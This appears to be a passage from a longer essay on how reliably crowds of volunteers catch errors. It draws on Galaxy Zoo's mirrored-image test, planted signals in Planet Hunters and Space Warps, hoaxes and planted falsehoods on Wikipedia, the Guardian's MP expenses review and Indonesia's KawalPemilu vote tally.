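AI classifiers now do much of this work, but they have similar trouble with rare species. In a Tasmanian project, landholders and volunteers classified 35,431 animal detections, and researchers ran the same images through a model trained on more than a million others. *Wildlife Conservation on Private Land* reports an average discrepancy of 11.7% between the two sets of labels for species with at least 50 detections. Both the people and the model were more likely to misclassify rarer species, so using one to check the other may help least with those species. *From pixels to conservation*,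 a 2026 review, adds that models trained on the Serengeti photographs often fail elsewhere.

### Galaxy Zoo and the mirrored galaxies

In the Serengeti, disagreement among volunteers was a good predictor of the crowd's mistakes, but Galaxy Zoo's volunteers shared a bias that no one could have detected from the votes on any single galaxy.

The Galaxy Zoo project opened in July 2007 and asked people to sort photographs of galaxies using six buttons, including one for clockwise spirals and one for anticlockwise spirals. By late November, about 85,000 people had cast 36 million votes, or around 39 per galaxy after the researchers removed duplicates. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, kept the spirals on which more than 80% of the votes agreed and counted 17,100 clockwise and 18,471 anticlockwise.

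The direction a spiral galaxy appears to turn depends on which side we see, so a universe without a preferred direction should show roughly equal numbers turning each way. Chance would typically move the counts about 94 away from an even split, but the volunteers' counts were 685 away, more than seven times as far. Either the universe has a preferred direction or the volunteers were biased towards one answer.

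To find out which, the researchers put altered copies of 91,303 images on the website. One copy of each was in black and white and two were mirrored. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so if the sky really had more anticlockwise spirals, clockwise should have led on the mirrored copies. But anticlockwise stayed ahead, with 6.0% of the votes against 5.5% for clockwise on the unmirrored copies and 5.9% against 5.6% on the mirrored ones. When Land and colleagues took a random sample and counted only the galaxies that passed the 80% threshold both unmirrored and mirrored, they found 739 of each kind. A real imbalance of up to about 2% of the total is still possible, compared with 3.9% in the original counts.

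Slightly more anticlockwise spirals reached the threshold because they received slightly more votes, not because volunteers mistook large numbers of clockwise galaxies for anticlockwise ones. About 35 strangers would have had to press the same wrong button to put a galaxy in the wrong group. The crowd was very reliable on individual galaxies. The astronomer Michael Longo had separately classified some of the same ones, and his labels contradicted the crowd's on ten out of about 2,400. Land and colleagues re-examined those ten images and concluded that the crowd had been right every time. Yet anyone who used the crowd's totals to study the universe would have reached a false conclusion.

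More volunteers would not have helped, because the error was correlated across the whole crowd. Land and colleagues could not establish the cause. People may find one direction easier to see, or the site's buttons and tutorial may have biased their answers.

To correct for this bias, the researchers lowered the threshold for clockwise galaxies to 78%, which evened out the counts. *Does the Universe Have a Handedness?* (2008) objects that this treats the bias as the same for all galaxies, although large, bright ones are much easier to judge. Land and colleagues also called the correction crude. *Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (2023), which used software to label the spirals, questions whether the sky is even. It argues that a biased selection should push the counts the same way everywhere instead of reversing between opposite halves of the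 sky. That argument is about the galaxies, though, and the volunteers' preference for one button is clear from the mirrored images alone.

The mirror test is useful beyond astronomy because it doesn't require an answer key. The researchers could use it without knowing which way any galaxy turned, as long as they knew how the answers should change when the picture was reversed.

### Why people miss things that seldom appear

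People have trouble telling rare things from common ones. They also fail to notice rare things that they would easily spot if those things appeared more often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The standard demonstration that rarity makes people miss more targets is a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which used a simulated airport baggage screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

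The earlier table of two batches therefore probably overstates the share of errors that its imaginary crowd would catch at the lower prevalence. For the same reason, an organiser who plants errors in half of the pieces will measure a higher catch rate than the crowd would achieve in ordinary work, where errors are less frequent.

The drop can be larger than in the original experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared in 10% of images or fewer. Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs among radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are often much rarer than those in the laboratory. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in a thousand have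 cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

One explanation for why people miss rare targets is habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who almost always answer "no" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have seen the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%.

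In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Forcing people to slow down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The result for pairs matters for crowds because a second viewer should catch much of what the first missed if the cause is wandering attention, since two people's minds are unlikely to wander at the same moment.

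Those experiments tested individuals and pairs, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain after dozens of volunteers vote. If reviewers err independently, voting would reduce the effect but not remove it, since a majority of five would catch 99.7% of targets when each person catches 93%, and 84% when each catches 70%.

### Simulated planets and simulated lenses

Two astronomy projects measured their volunteers' catch rates directly by adding artificial signals to real data. Because the researchers controlled the strength of these signals, they could also see how weak a signal could get before volunteers stopped catching it.

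Planet Hunters used data from Kepler, a space telescope that recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light. Volunteers looked at a graph of one star's brightness over 33.5 days and drew boxes around any dips. Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (*Planet Hunters*, 2012) made 6,494 test graphs by taking real ones and subtracting the light a simulated planet would block. The simulated planets were 2 to 15 times as wide as the Earth and circled their stars in less than 15 days. Volunteers learned that a graph contained a simulated planet only after they had answered.

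On average ten people examined each graph, and the vote gave more weight to those who did well on the simulations or usually agreed with the majority. The project caught 85% or more of the planets at least four times as wide as the Earth, 75% of those three to four times as wide, and 40% of those two to three times as wide.

The fall is steep because the depth of the dip depends on the square of the planet's width, so halving the width leaves a quarter of the signal. A planet four times as wide as the Earth dims a star like the Sun by about 0.13%, one twice as wide by 0.03%, and the Earth itself by 0.008%. Volunteers caught 97% of the simulations with dips deeper than 0.13%. Schwamb and colleagues expected Earth-sized planets to be nearly impossible to find by eye.

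Volunteers were as likely to recognise a planet from two faint dips in a star's brightness as from 18. Kepler's software could combine repeated dips until a signal stood out from the noise, but the volunteers judged each dip separately.

As a check on the simulations, the researchers looked at 330 planet candidates that the Kepler team had already found. Volunteers caught over 80% of the larger ones, similar to the rate for simulated planets. They caught only 20% of those two to three times as wide as the Earth, half the rate for simulated planets in the same range. The main reason was that the real planets tended towards the small end of that range, so the simulations included too many easy cases. The researchers found no significant difference between real and simulated dips of the same depth.

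The project also produced many flags for each discovery. The volunteers' votes flagged 5,511 stars, or 3.5% of the total. Pulsating stars, whose flickering looks like a series of dips, made up more than a third of the candidates at one stage. After further filtering and a second round with 137 mostly experienced volunteers, 1,220 stars remained. Most of these were already in catalogues of planets or of paired stars that eclipse each other. The science team examined the last 75 and kept seven, all planet candidates that Kepler's first search had missed. Improved software later found the same seven.

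Space Warps looked for gravitational lenses, which are rarer still. A gravitational lens occurs when one galaxy lies almost exactly behind another, and the nearer one's gravity bends the farther one's light into arcs or multiple images. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015), in *Space Warps*, expected about one lens in every 5,000 images. Around 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of 430,000 images in eight months.

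At first, two in every five images were for training. Half of these contained a simulated lens and half contained no lens, and volunteers learned immediately whether they had judged each one correctly. The share of training images fell to one in ten as volunteers gained experience, but the researchers always kept some to keep volunteers alert.

Software used the training images to estimate each volunteer's catch rate and false alarm rate, then updated the odds for every real image in the way described earlier for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each image started with a probability of 0.0002. Suppose that everyone who sees it has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Each "lens" vote then multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and after four such votes in a row the odds are

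0.0002 × 18⁴ ≈ 21

which is a probability of just over 95%, the threshold for accepting a candidate. Four "no lens" votes in a row would multiply the odds by about 0.105 each time and bring the image below the rejection threshold of one in ten million.

With this system, the project caught 94% of the simulated lenses in the first stage, though the researchers expected only 15% of the accepted images to contain a real lens. When they repeated the analysis with every volunteer weighted equally, the catch rate stayed below 80%. Weighting had made little difference in Galaxy Zoo, where each galaxy had about 39 votes. A Space Warps image typically had only about ten, so each volunteer's skill mattered more.

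Volunteers did much worse on real lenses. *Space Warps II* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) compared their results with 59 lenses that earlier software searches had found in the same images. The volunteers caught 39 of them (66%) in the first stage, and five of those dropped out in the second.

Much of the gap was predictable, since the researchers had left out simulated lenses that were hard to see. Most of the real lenses that volunteers missed were faint or close to the bright galaxy in front. The software that found them had first subtracted that galaxy's light, but the volunteers never saw images with the light removed. Still, about half of the 15 lenses that the software found and the volunteers missed had blue smudges that should have been fairly easy to notice.

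More and colleagues checked whether fewer people had looked at the missed lenses, or whether the lenses lay near the edge of the image, but neither explained the misses. Skilled volunteers had often marked these lenses correctly before a run of less skilled people voted "no lens" and overruled them, even though the software gave skilled volunteers' votes more weight. Using only the votes of expert volunteers would have raised the catch rate to about 80%, but with more false alarms.

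The volunteers also found 59 new candidates that the earlier software searches had missed, 29 of them promising. Some were red, although nearly all the simulated lenses in the training were blue. In another, a small galaxy cut an arc into two fragments, each of which would have been too short for the software to count. In a later search, *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)* (2020) found that volunteers produced about twice as many lens candidates as an algorithm did. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the algorithm, because it left out known lenses that the algorithm had identified correctly. Still, people could recognise variations on what they had learned to look for, as long as the signal was strong enough to see.

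### Hanny's Voorwerp

Galaxy Zoo's best-known discovery was something nobody had asked about, so no planted signal could have tested whether volunteers would notice it.

A few weeks after the project began, Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying a spiral galaxy when she noticed a strange blob below it. None of the six buttons covered it. She asked about it on the project's forum, and the blob became known as Hanny's Voorwerp, Dutch for "Hanny's object". Lintott, Schawinski and their co-authors, including van Arkel, proposed in *Galaxy Zoo* (2009) that it might be the light echo of a quasar, an extremely bright galactic centre. According to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014), the glowing gas shows that the centre of the neighbouring galaxy shut down within roughly the last 100,000 years. The discovery led to a search that found more than 40 similar clouds.

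*Galaxy Zoo* (2011) points out that other volunteers had seen the object before van Arkel, but she was the first to ask about it. The others presumably classified the spiral and moved on, as the website had asked them to do. Their votes could be correct without recording the blob. Without the forum, van Arkel would have left only a vote like theirs.

Galaxy Zoo volunteers also discovered a class of small green galaxies, the "Green Peas", through their own research. In the later lens search, people on the Space Warps forum pointed out some highly probable lenses that both the vote and the algorithm had missed. They also reported simulated lenses that looked wrong, which helped the researchers estimate that about 5% of their simulations were unrealistic.

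These successes can't give us a catch rate, because nobody knows how many other strange objects volunteers saw and never mentioned. A forum also depends on people who care enough to write, and *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* credits the simple classification task with building that community. A worker paid by the piece would have less reason to stop and ask about an odd object.

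## What do Wikipedia's patrollers remove, and what survives them?

Wikipedia's volunteers check text that anyone can write, and some of the writers lie. But the volunteers have more to work with than a photograph, because they can search the web, look up sources, see what else the same person has written and discuss doubtful cases with each other. Wikipedia also stores old versions of its pages, so researchers can trace when an error appeared and when someone removed it.

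### How patrol works

On English Wikipedia, most edits go live as soon as someone saves them. They also appear in a public list of recent changes, which volunteers watch for vandalism. A program called ClueBot NG undoes some bad edits automatically. A volunteer who spots another can restore the previous version (editors call this reverting), send the writer a standard warning and check the writer's other recent edits.

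New articles go through their own queue. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) describes how it has worked since November 2007. A trusted editor looks at each new article and either marks it as legitimate or adds a notice flagging it as a possible hoax. Patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Editors then discuss each flagged article and either delete it or clear it. Of the deletions, 88% came within a day of the flag.

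Neither system guarantees a second look. An error that gets past the patrollers stays until a reader or another editor happens to notice it.

Some language editions check edits before publication instead. Bayer (2023), in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, summarises a study of 17 editions, including the German, Polish and Russian ones, that use a system called FlaggedRevs. It typically hides newcomers' edits from readers until a trusted editor approves them. The study found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight and found little evidence that it put contributors off, but the quality of submitted edits did not measurably improve. Approval can also be slow. In 2023, half of the edits by unregistered users on Russian Wikipedia waited more than 13 days. FlaggedRevs should do little about a false statement that looks fine, because reviewers see the same edit,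 only earlier.

### How long hoax articles last

Kumar and colleagues studied the 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that had gone through patrol and that editors had later flagged and deleted as hoaxes. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of patrol, which in practice means during patrol. The share rose to only 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year.

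The longer a hoax has survived, the more likely it is to keep surviving. Of 1,000 hoaxes, about 80 outlast the first day. Of those 80, about 40 (50%) last at least another month, and about 14 (18%) last at least another year.

These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has found, so they don't give a catch rate for hoaxes in general. Kumar and colleagues counted 12,901 hoaxes that the patroller flagged and 2,692 that the patroller let through, a catch rate of 83%. If another 3,000 had got through and were still on the site, the true rate would be 69%. Some hoaxes had certainly gone unnoticed. The researchers trained a program to recognise hoaxes and ran it on Wikipedia's history, and it found an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, that had been on the site for six years and eleven months. It also found a hoax about an invented children's author that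 had lasted 19 months.

Editors seldom flagged a real article by mistake, at least by their own later judgment. After discussion, they cleared 960 articles, about 4% of those flagged. But the study used these discussions to determine which articles were hoaxes, so if editors deleted an article about something real, the study counted it as a hoax.

Readers provided a weak second check. Twenty-four hoaxes had more than 10,000 page views each, and 375 had more than 1,000. If one view in a thousand had led to a flag, a hoax would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting through 10,000 views, so we would expect at most one such hoax among the 21,218. Each hoax had fewer readers than views, because some views came from automated programs and some people visit a page repeatedly. Readers with doubts may also not know how to flag an article, or may not bother.

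Two things could explain why old hoaxes are so hard to remove. Patrollers remove the crude ones first, so those that remain are better made. Pages also get less attention after patrol, so even a clumsy hoax can last if the patroller was careless and few people open the page. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that survival times can't show which explanation applies to a given hoax, so they compared the articles themselves and then ran an experiment.

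### Why good formatting works

The comparison used 301 successful hoaxes and equal numbers of three other kinds of article created on the same days. A hoax counted as successful if it lasted at least a month and had at least five views a day. In the table, "plain text" is an article without its links, footnotes, images and other formatting, so a low share means the article looks more like a typical Wikipedia page.

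| | Real, never flagged | Real, wrongly flagged | Successful hoax | Hoax caught in patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Author registered less than an hour before | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Title already appeared in another article | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |

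Successful hoaxes had almost as many links as real articles, while real articles that editors wrongly flagged had few. Patrollers seem to treat good formatting as a sign of honesty, so they miss polished hoaxes and suspect honest newcomers who don't know Wikipedia's style. The last row is a better guide to what is real, but a patroller can't see it by reading the article.

Kumar and colleagues paired 64 successful hoaxes with 64 real articles of similar length and formatting, making 320 pairs. Ten paid online workers judged which article in each pair was the hoax. They could read the articles but not search the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' program was right on 86% of the same pairs.

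The comparison unfairly favored the program, which also had data on the author's history and on how other articles referred to the subject. When the researchers limited it to the article's appearance, it was right only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. This was expected, because they had chosen real articles that looked like the hoaxes. Reading the text therefore worked better than measuring it, and the program beat the workers because it had information from outside the article. Patrollers may look up that information, so the workers' 66% describes casual readers better than patrollers.

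The workers tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links. The hardest third of the hoaxes to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. Workers judged the hardest hoax, an article on a Malaysian television channel called TV5, correctly only 33% of the time. A majority vote among five workers would be right just 21% of the time. The workers also mistook an article on a real Philippine radio station for a hoax in most of its pairs. That article was very short and clumsily written, and it had no links. Formatting has become an even poorer guide since 2016, because AI systems can write a long, tidy article in seconds.

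Kumar and colleagues conclude that faking an article's content is easy but faking its relation to other articles is not. Other Wikipedia articles had usually mentioned a real subject for more than a year before it got its own page. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first mention came less than an hour before the article, compared with under 5% for real articles. Unregistered users had added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for real subjects. Kumar's team suspects that many of the unregistered users who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers themselves. However, an editor of Chinese Wikipedia known as Zhemao managed to fake these relations by inventing a network of articles.

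### False sentences planted in real articles

The hoax study covers only whole articles, because Wikipedia has no notice that marks a single fact in an otherwise sound article as a hoax. Several people have planted false sentences to measure how editors deal with them.

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications professor, made 13 false changes to different Wikipedia articles, some obvious and others subtle. He wrote in a post, which the CommerceNet blog reproduced, that he had planned to leave them up for about two weeks and expected most to survive. Editors removed all 13 within three hours.

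The removal of all 13 errors is closer to one observation than to 13, so it doesn't establish a catch rate of 100%. Magnus (2009), a philosopher, explains in *On Trusting Wikipedia* that Halavais had made all the changes from one account. A single editor noticed that the account was responsible for bad changes and undid every one, which Magnus calls an association effect. If editors had only a 10% chance of noticing each error, they would still have had a 75% chance (1 − 0.9¹³) of noticing at least one of the 13, and one was enough to expose the rest.

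Being able to connect edits by the same author is also a strength of Wikipedia's patrol. Editors could see that the 13 errors came from one author. If an organiser had sent each edit to a different reviewer without the author's name, the reviewers would have had to catch all 13 separately.

Other informal tests had the opposite result. *Wikipedia != Authoritative?* describes how Frozen North, a contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, inserted five errors over five days. All five stayed until Frozen North removed them. Magnus also cites the journalist Dan Tynan, who added an invented fact to a technology executive's biography. It lasted three months, during which people made nearly 200 other edits to the page.

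In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) tried to measure how often editors quickly correct small errors. In November and December 2007, Magnus added "fibs" of one or two sentences to articles about famous dead philosophers, without signing in, and took steps to make the fibs hard to connect to one another. One fib was that Spinoza sold stolen jewellery, and another was that the Vienna Circle played a card game called Whistenschaft. Magnus removed any that remained after 48 hours.

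Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists the raw results for each of 36 fibs. Editors reverted 15, marked three as doubtful and left the other 18 alone, so they caught half. But some catches were linked despite the precautions. One editor removed false claims about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green in a row after about five hours, and another did the same with Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas after three quarters of an hour. After adjusting for these links and other factors, Magnus counted 10 catches out of 28, or 36%.

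Like the hoaxes, the fibs tended to disappear quickly or not at all. Editors caught 16 of the 36 within nine hours, but only two of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of two and a quarter hours, and about twice that for less prominent articles.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found that the catch rate had not improved. Between July and November 2022, Magnus added 33 of the same fibs, word for word, one at a time and from different internet addresses. Bayer reports that editors corrected 12 of them within 48 hours, again 36%. The exact match is partly luck, since with only 33 trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 53%.

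Magnus removed the surviving fibs after two days, so nobody knows how many of them readers would have found later. The tests also don't measure false alarms. An editor who reverted every unsourced sentence from an unregistered user would have caught all the fibs and also removed many true sentences. Magnus sees no reason to expect the same 36% on other topics.

### Citations that become wrong later

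Patrollers check new edits, but an article can also become wrong without being edited, as when a journal retracts a scientific paper that the article cites. The citation may have been reasonable when an editor added it, and the retraction doesn't create a new edit for patrollers to check.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. They judged that 71.6% had needed repair. Editors had added 51.5% of all 1,181 before the paper was retracted, and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

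Each of the 20.1% was a local error that a patroller could have caught by looking up the paper, though few people would think to check. In the larger group, there was nothing to find on the day of the edit, so somebody had to compare the article with a list of retractions later.

The citations of retracted papers that needed repair stayed up for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only when someone removed it or added a visible warning in the text. They didn't count notices in the list of references, since many readers never look there, and a looser definition would have given a shorter time. But by October 2024, the articles that cited retracted papers without a warning in the text had received more than 250 million views.

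Computers can easily compare citations with a list of retracted papers. A program called RetractionBot does this and marks the matches, and Shi and colleagues found that editors repaired the marked citations faster. The study is observational, so the marked citations may also have differed in other ways. An editor still has to decide whether to remove the sentence that cites the paper, find a better source or only add a warning. Somebody also has to keep the bot running. *Single-page Edition* (2024), a June issue of the Wikipedia editors' newspaper The Signpost, announced that RetractionBot was "back to life", which suggests that it had stopped for a while.

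Editors were also quicker when the paper was free to read or when people had discussed it on Twitter before the retraction, and slower when other scientists had cited it often. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may find it hard to challenge a source that looks authoritative, much as the online workers trusted a well-formatted hoax. The delay also varied by subject. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives a median of 228 days for the physical sciences, the fastest field.

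### When the reviewers protect the error

All these cases depend on editors wanting to remove the false claims they notice. Kharazian and colleagues studied Croatian Wikipedia, a small edition where a few editors gained control and misinformation persisted. Shi and colleagues cite this research as evidence that a few people can come to control smaller editions.

This kind of capture defeats the safeguards described so far. A newcomer may spot a false claim and remove it, but the people who settle the dispute want the claim to stay. If they can also block the newcomer, the next vote will look more united than the last. Adding patrollers won't help if the group in charge decides who may patrol.

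English Wikipedia went through a similar process with a better outcome. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) reviews a political science paper that followed 63 articles on subjects such as homeopathy from 2001 to 2020. The articles became more critical of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and the paper traces this back to early disputes over how to apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule. Editors sympathetic to such claims lost many of these disputes, and over time they left or the community sanctioned them. The remaining editors faced less opposition and interpreted the rule more and more firmly against the claims.

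The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The author did not publish the classification of editors into two camps, so other researchers can't check it. The definitions also counted conservatism with one camp and liberalism with the other, which mixes political views with views about evidence. But if editors who lose disputes tend to leave, agreement among those who remain is partly a result of who left. This mechanism happened to favour accuracy on homeopathy, but according to the review it is not always good.

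Capture also makes the measurements unreliable. Kumar and colleagues treated editors' decision to delete an article as proof that it was a hoax. In a captured edition, the same method would count every accurate article the controlling group deleted as a successful catch.

### What separates quick catches from survivors

Editors often remove a false sentence without knowing that it is false. Magnus's invented claim that Michel Foucault had painted the Eiffel Tower lasted three minutes, and the editor who removed it sent a standard warning about missing sources. Another editor removed a fib about Martin Heidegger's nickname because it gave "undue weight" to something trivial. None of the fibs had a citation, so a false claim with a convincing footnote might well survive longer. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013) similarly reported that obvious vandalism by then rarely lasted more than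 a few seconds, but fabrication persisted, and editors had listed 198 of the largest hoaxes they had caught.

Catching an error quickly also depends on someone having a reason to look at the page. Magnus's claim that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol lasted the full 48 hours. Four hours later, a vandal replaced a few sentences of the article with sexual nonsense. This drew an editor to the page, who undid the vandalism immediately and two minutes later marked the wrestling claim as needing a citation.

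Editors watch some pages more closely than others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when many editors were watching the relevant pages, Wikipedia was able to block false content and provide well-sourced health information, according to Avieson's *Editors, sources and the go back button*. Wikipedia's overall accuracy is more mixed. Magnus reanalysed *Nature*'s 2005 comparison and found an average of 3.9 errors per Wikipedia article and 3.0 per *Encyclopædia Britannica* article. More of the Wikipedia articles had no errors, but two were worse than any of *Britannica*'s.

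Some errors survive because no single page looks wrong. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reports an estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false. The researchers who made the estimate built an AI system that finds possible conflicts and shows them to human editors.

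An error that stays on Wikipedia long enough can also gain a published source that seems to support it. In 2011 a prankster credited the invention of the toaster to a university friend named Alan MacMasters. The online magazine Input uses the case to explain how a journalist can repeat a false, unsourced claim from Wikipedia, and a later editor can then cite the journalist's article to support it. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example, an invented Aboriginal god called "Jar'Edo Wens" that at least one nonfiction book listed as real before editors exposed the hoax in 2015. An editor looking for a source to check the claim could have found one in print.

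## What does the public find in spending records and contracts?

A citizen who finds an improper expense claim or an unbuilt flood wall can only report it, while a Wikipedia editor can delete a false sentence directly. Somebody with more authority has to check the citizen's report and act on it. The people under review also have more at stake than a Wikipedia hoaxer does, and they often control the records the public sees.

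### British MPs' expenses

In May 2009 the Daily Telegraph began publishing stories from a leaked disk of expense claims by British members of Parliament. In June the House of Commons released its own copies of the claims, with many details blacked out. The Guardian, a rival newspaper, put these pages online and asked readers to review them. *Abort?* (Belam, 2011) reports that by 6 March 2011, 27,697 readers had reviewed 223,425 of the 458,832 pages, or 49%.

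*Crowdsourcing in Investigative Journalism* (Vehkoo, 2013) reports that readers reviewed around 170,000 documents in the first 80 hours of the Guardian's crowdsourcing project, about three quarters of the total they had reached 20 months later. The average reader reviewed eight pages, but Simon Rogers, the Guardian's data editor, said in an interview for Bouchart's *Crowdsourcing Data at the Guardian Datablog* that one person had reviewed 30,000.

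The website asked readers to label each page as a claim or a receipt and to rate it, from "not interesting" to "someone should investigate this". Readers could also type in the amounts, which the newspaper hoped to add up. Willison (2009), the site's developer, calls this data entry a mistake in *Crowdsourced document analysis and MP expenses*. Other readers would have had to check the figures, and as the story faded, even one person was unlikely to enter them for a given page. Rogers agreed that the numbers were never reliable enough to use. But the "investigate this" button worked very well as a source of tips.

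*MPs' Expenses* (2009), a Guardian story about what readers had found, mentions hundreds of pieces of information and describes three cases:

- Nigel Evans had claimed an average of £375 a month for mobile phone bills over four years, and had bought four digital cameras in 18 months.
- Oliver Heald had twice claimed £250 of petty cash for the same month. Heald blamed mislabelled forms and said the yearly totals had stayed within the limit.
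- Mark Pritchard had claimed £131.60 for a Conservative advert in a local newspaper. The rules did not allow claims for party campaigning, but Pritchard remembered the advert as one for a meeting with constituents.

The Pritchard claim, if it is an error, is a local one, since one page and a knowledge of the rules are enough to raise the question. Heald's is a cross-piece error. A claim for September's petty cash looks normal on the September form and could pass for a late claim on the October form, so a reader has to see both. If the website had handed out pages at random, even the person who read 30,000 of them would have had about a 0.4% chance of getting both forms. But readers could choose an MP and go through that person's claims. Tony Hacking, who reported Evans's cameras and phone bills, lived in Evans's constituency and had compared the claims with those of a neighbouring MP.

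None of this matched the Telegraph's reporting, which, according to Vehkoo, had already covered all the major misconduct. The comparison is unfair to the readers, because the Telegraph's journalists had the uncensored files. Belam, who worked for the Guardian, concedes in *Whatever Paul Waugh thinks* (2010) that the blacked-out pages could never have led readers to an MP's claim for a duck house, one of the Telegraph's best-known stories. More readers would not have helped, because the evidence was missing from every copy they could see.

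Readers also raised false alarms. The Guardian ran a story saying an MP had claimed for a visit to a tanning salon, but a reader had misread the handwriting on the receipt, which said "training". Willison wanted every reader to look at a different page, which covers the most pages but leaves no second reader to notice a mistake. Journalists were supposed to be the second check, but they also missed this one.

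Other suspicions had innocent explanations, according to the MPs. News Sniffer, an archive of news pages, preserves one outlet's replies to readers who had emailed it about their MPs. One reader asked why Charles Clarke kept paying a charity for the elderly, and Clarke answered that the charity owned the building where he rented his office. Another noticed phone bills in the name of "Ms S Jowell" among Tessa Jowell's claims. Her spokesman said the phone company had made a typing error. The outlet had thousands of such emails, and its journalists had to check the receipts and contact the MPs about each claim.

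When Parliament released about 30,000 more pages in December 2009, Willison's team split them into small assignments, such as the claims of one group of MPs. Each assignment had its own progress bar and a minimum number of reviewers per page. Readers finished every assignment, and Belam credits the smaller tasks. The smaller tasks may have helped, but finishing the second batch is weak evidence that they did, because the first website's readers had reviewed more than five times as many pages in 80 hours.

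Willison also describes a trade-off between independence and motivation. To avoid biasing readers, the first website hid how others had marked each page, so it felt like "a ghost town". The second displayed the most active reviewers and the pages with the most tags. People enjoyed it more, but seeing where others have already found something makes reviewers more likely to all look in the same places.

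Belam accepted that the project could be considered a failure in one way, because readers left half of the documents unread. Paul Lewis, a Guardian reporter, replied that the aim had been to get stories. A newspaper can use one good find from 10,000 pages, but an auditor can't approve accounts that are half unread. The Guardian's figures measure how much people read, but not what share of the problems in those pages they caught.

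### Indonesia's tally sheets

Having the public type in numbers failed at the Guardian but worked in Indonesia five years later. Indonesians elected a president on 9 July 2014, and both candidates claimed victory the same day. Officials count votes at each polling station, then add up the results at five higher levels, which takes weeks and gives people many chances to change the figures. That year, for the first time, the election commission put scans of the handwritten polling station forms on its website. Anyone could view them, but someone had to type in the numbers from nearly half a million images before the votes could be added up.

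A group of Indonesian technologists built a website called KawalPemilu ("guard the election") to turn the scans into numbers. *Indonesia's Kawal Pemilu* (Graft, Verhulst and Young, 2016) describes how the five founders recruited typists through people they trusted. Each founder chose ten friends, who each invited ten more, and so on, and after three days the project had more than 700 volunteers. The volunteers worked on a private page that showed a scanned form beside boxes for the figures and let them report errors on the form. The public website updated the totals every ten minutes.

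By the fifth day after the election, the volunteers had typed in 470,000 forms, or 97% of the total, and the project had spent $54. They averaged about 670 forms each, compared with eight pages for the average Guardian reader. The volunteers had a narrower task, they were competing to do the most, and the country was waiting for the result.

The official result gave Joko Widodo 53.15% and Prabowo Subianto 46.85%, a gap of more than six percentage points. KawalPemilu's count differed from the official one by only 0.14%, according to KrASIA's *KawalPemilu returns to monitor the Indonesian election with the help of technology*.

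Tally sheets suit a crowd because the numbers on them can be checked against each other. Suppose a form records 180 votes for one candidate, 120 for the other and 300 in total. If a typist enters 810 instead of 180, the votes no longer add up to 300. The counts from a village's polling stations must also add up to the village's official total. If an official changes the village figure, the error shows only when the forms are compared, but a computer can find it as soon as volunteers have typed them in. Most other kinds of work, including an AI system's argument, have no rule as simple as addition for how the parts should fit together.

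Checking the addition won't catch votes moved before the form is filled in. If a polling officer moves 30 votes from one candidate to the other, the form will show 150 and 150, and the total will still be 300. Only someone who saw the count could know the form is false. *Open election data + mass interaction = Indonesian public as watchdog*, an article in The Conversation, says some volunteers compared the scans with photographs of the tallies taken by members of the public. Others looked for missing witness signatures and signs of tampering.

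At least three other groups built similar websites, and the article reports that they all reached the same result. One of them, Kawal Suara, relied on an open crowd instead of trusted friends. Its users came from about 7,000 internet addresses, according to Rappler. Because the groups agreed, careless typists or infiltrators are unlikely to have distorted the totals. But every group typed from the same scans, so their agreement is not evidence that the forms were accurate.

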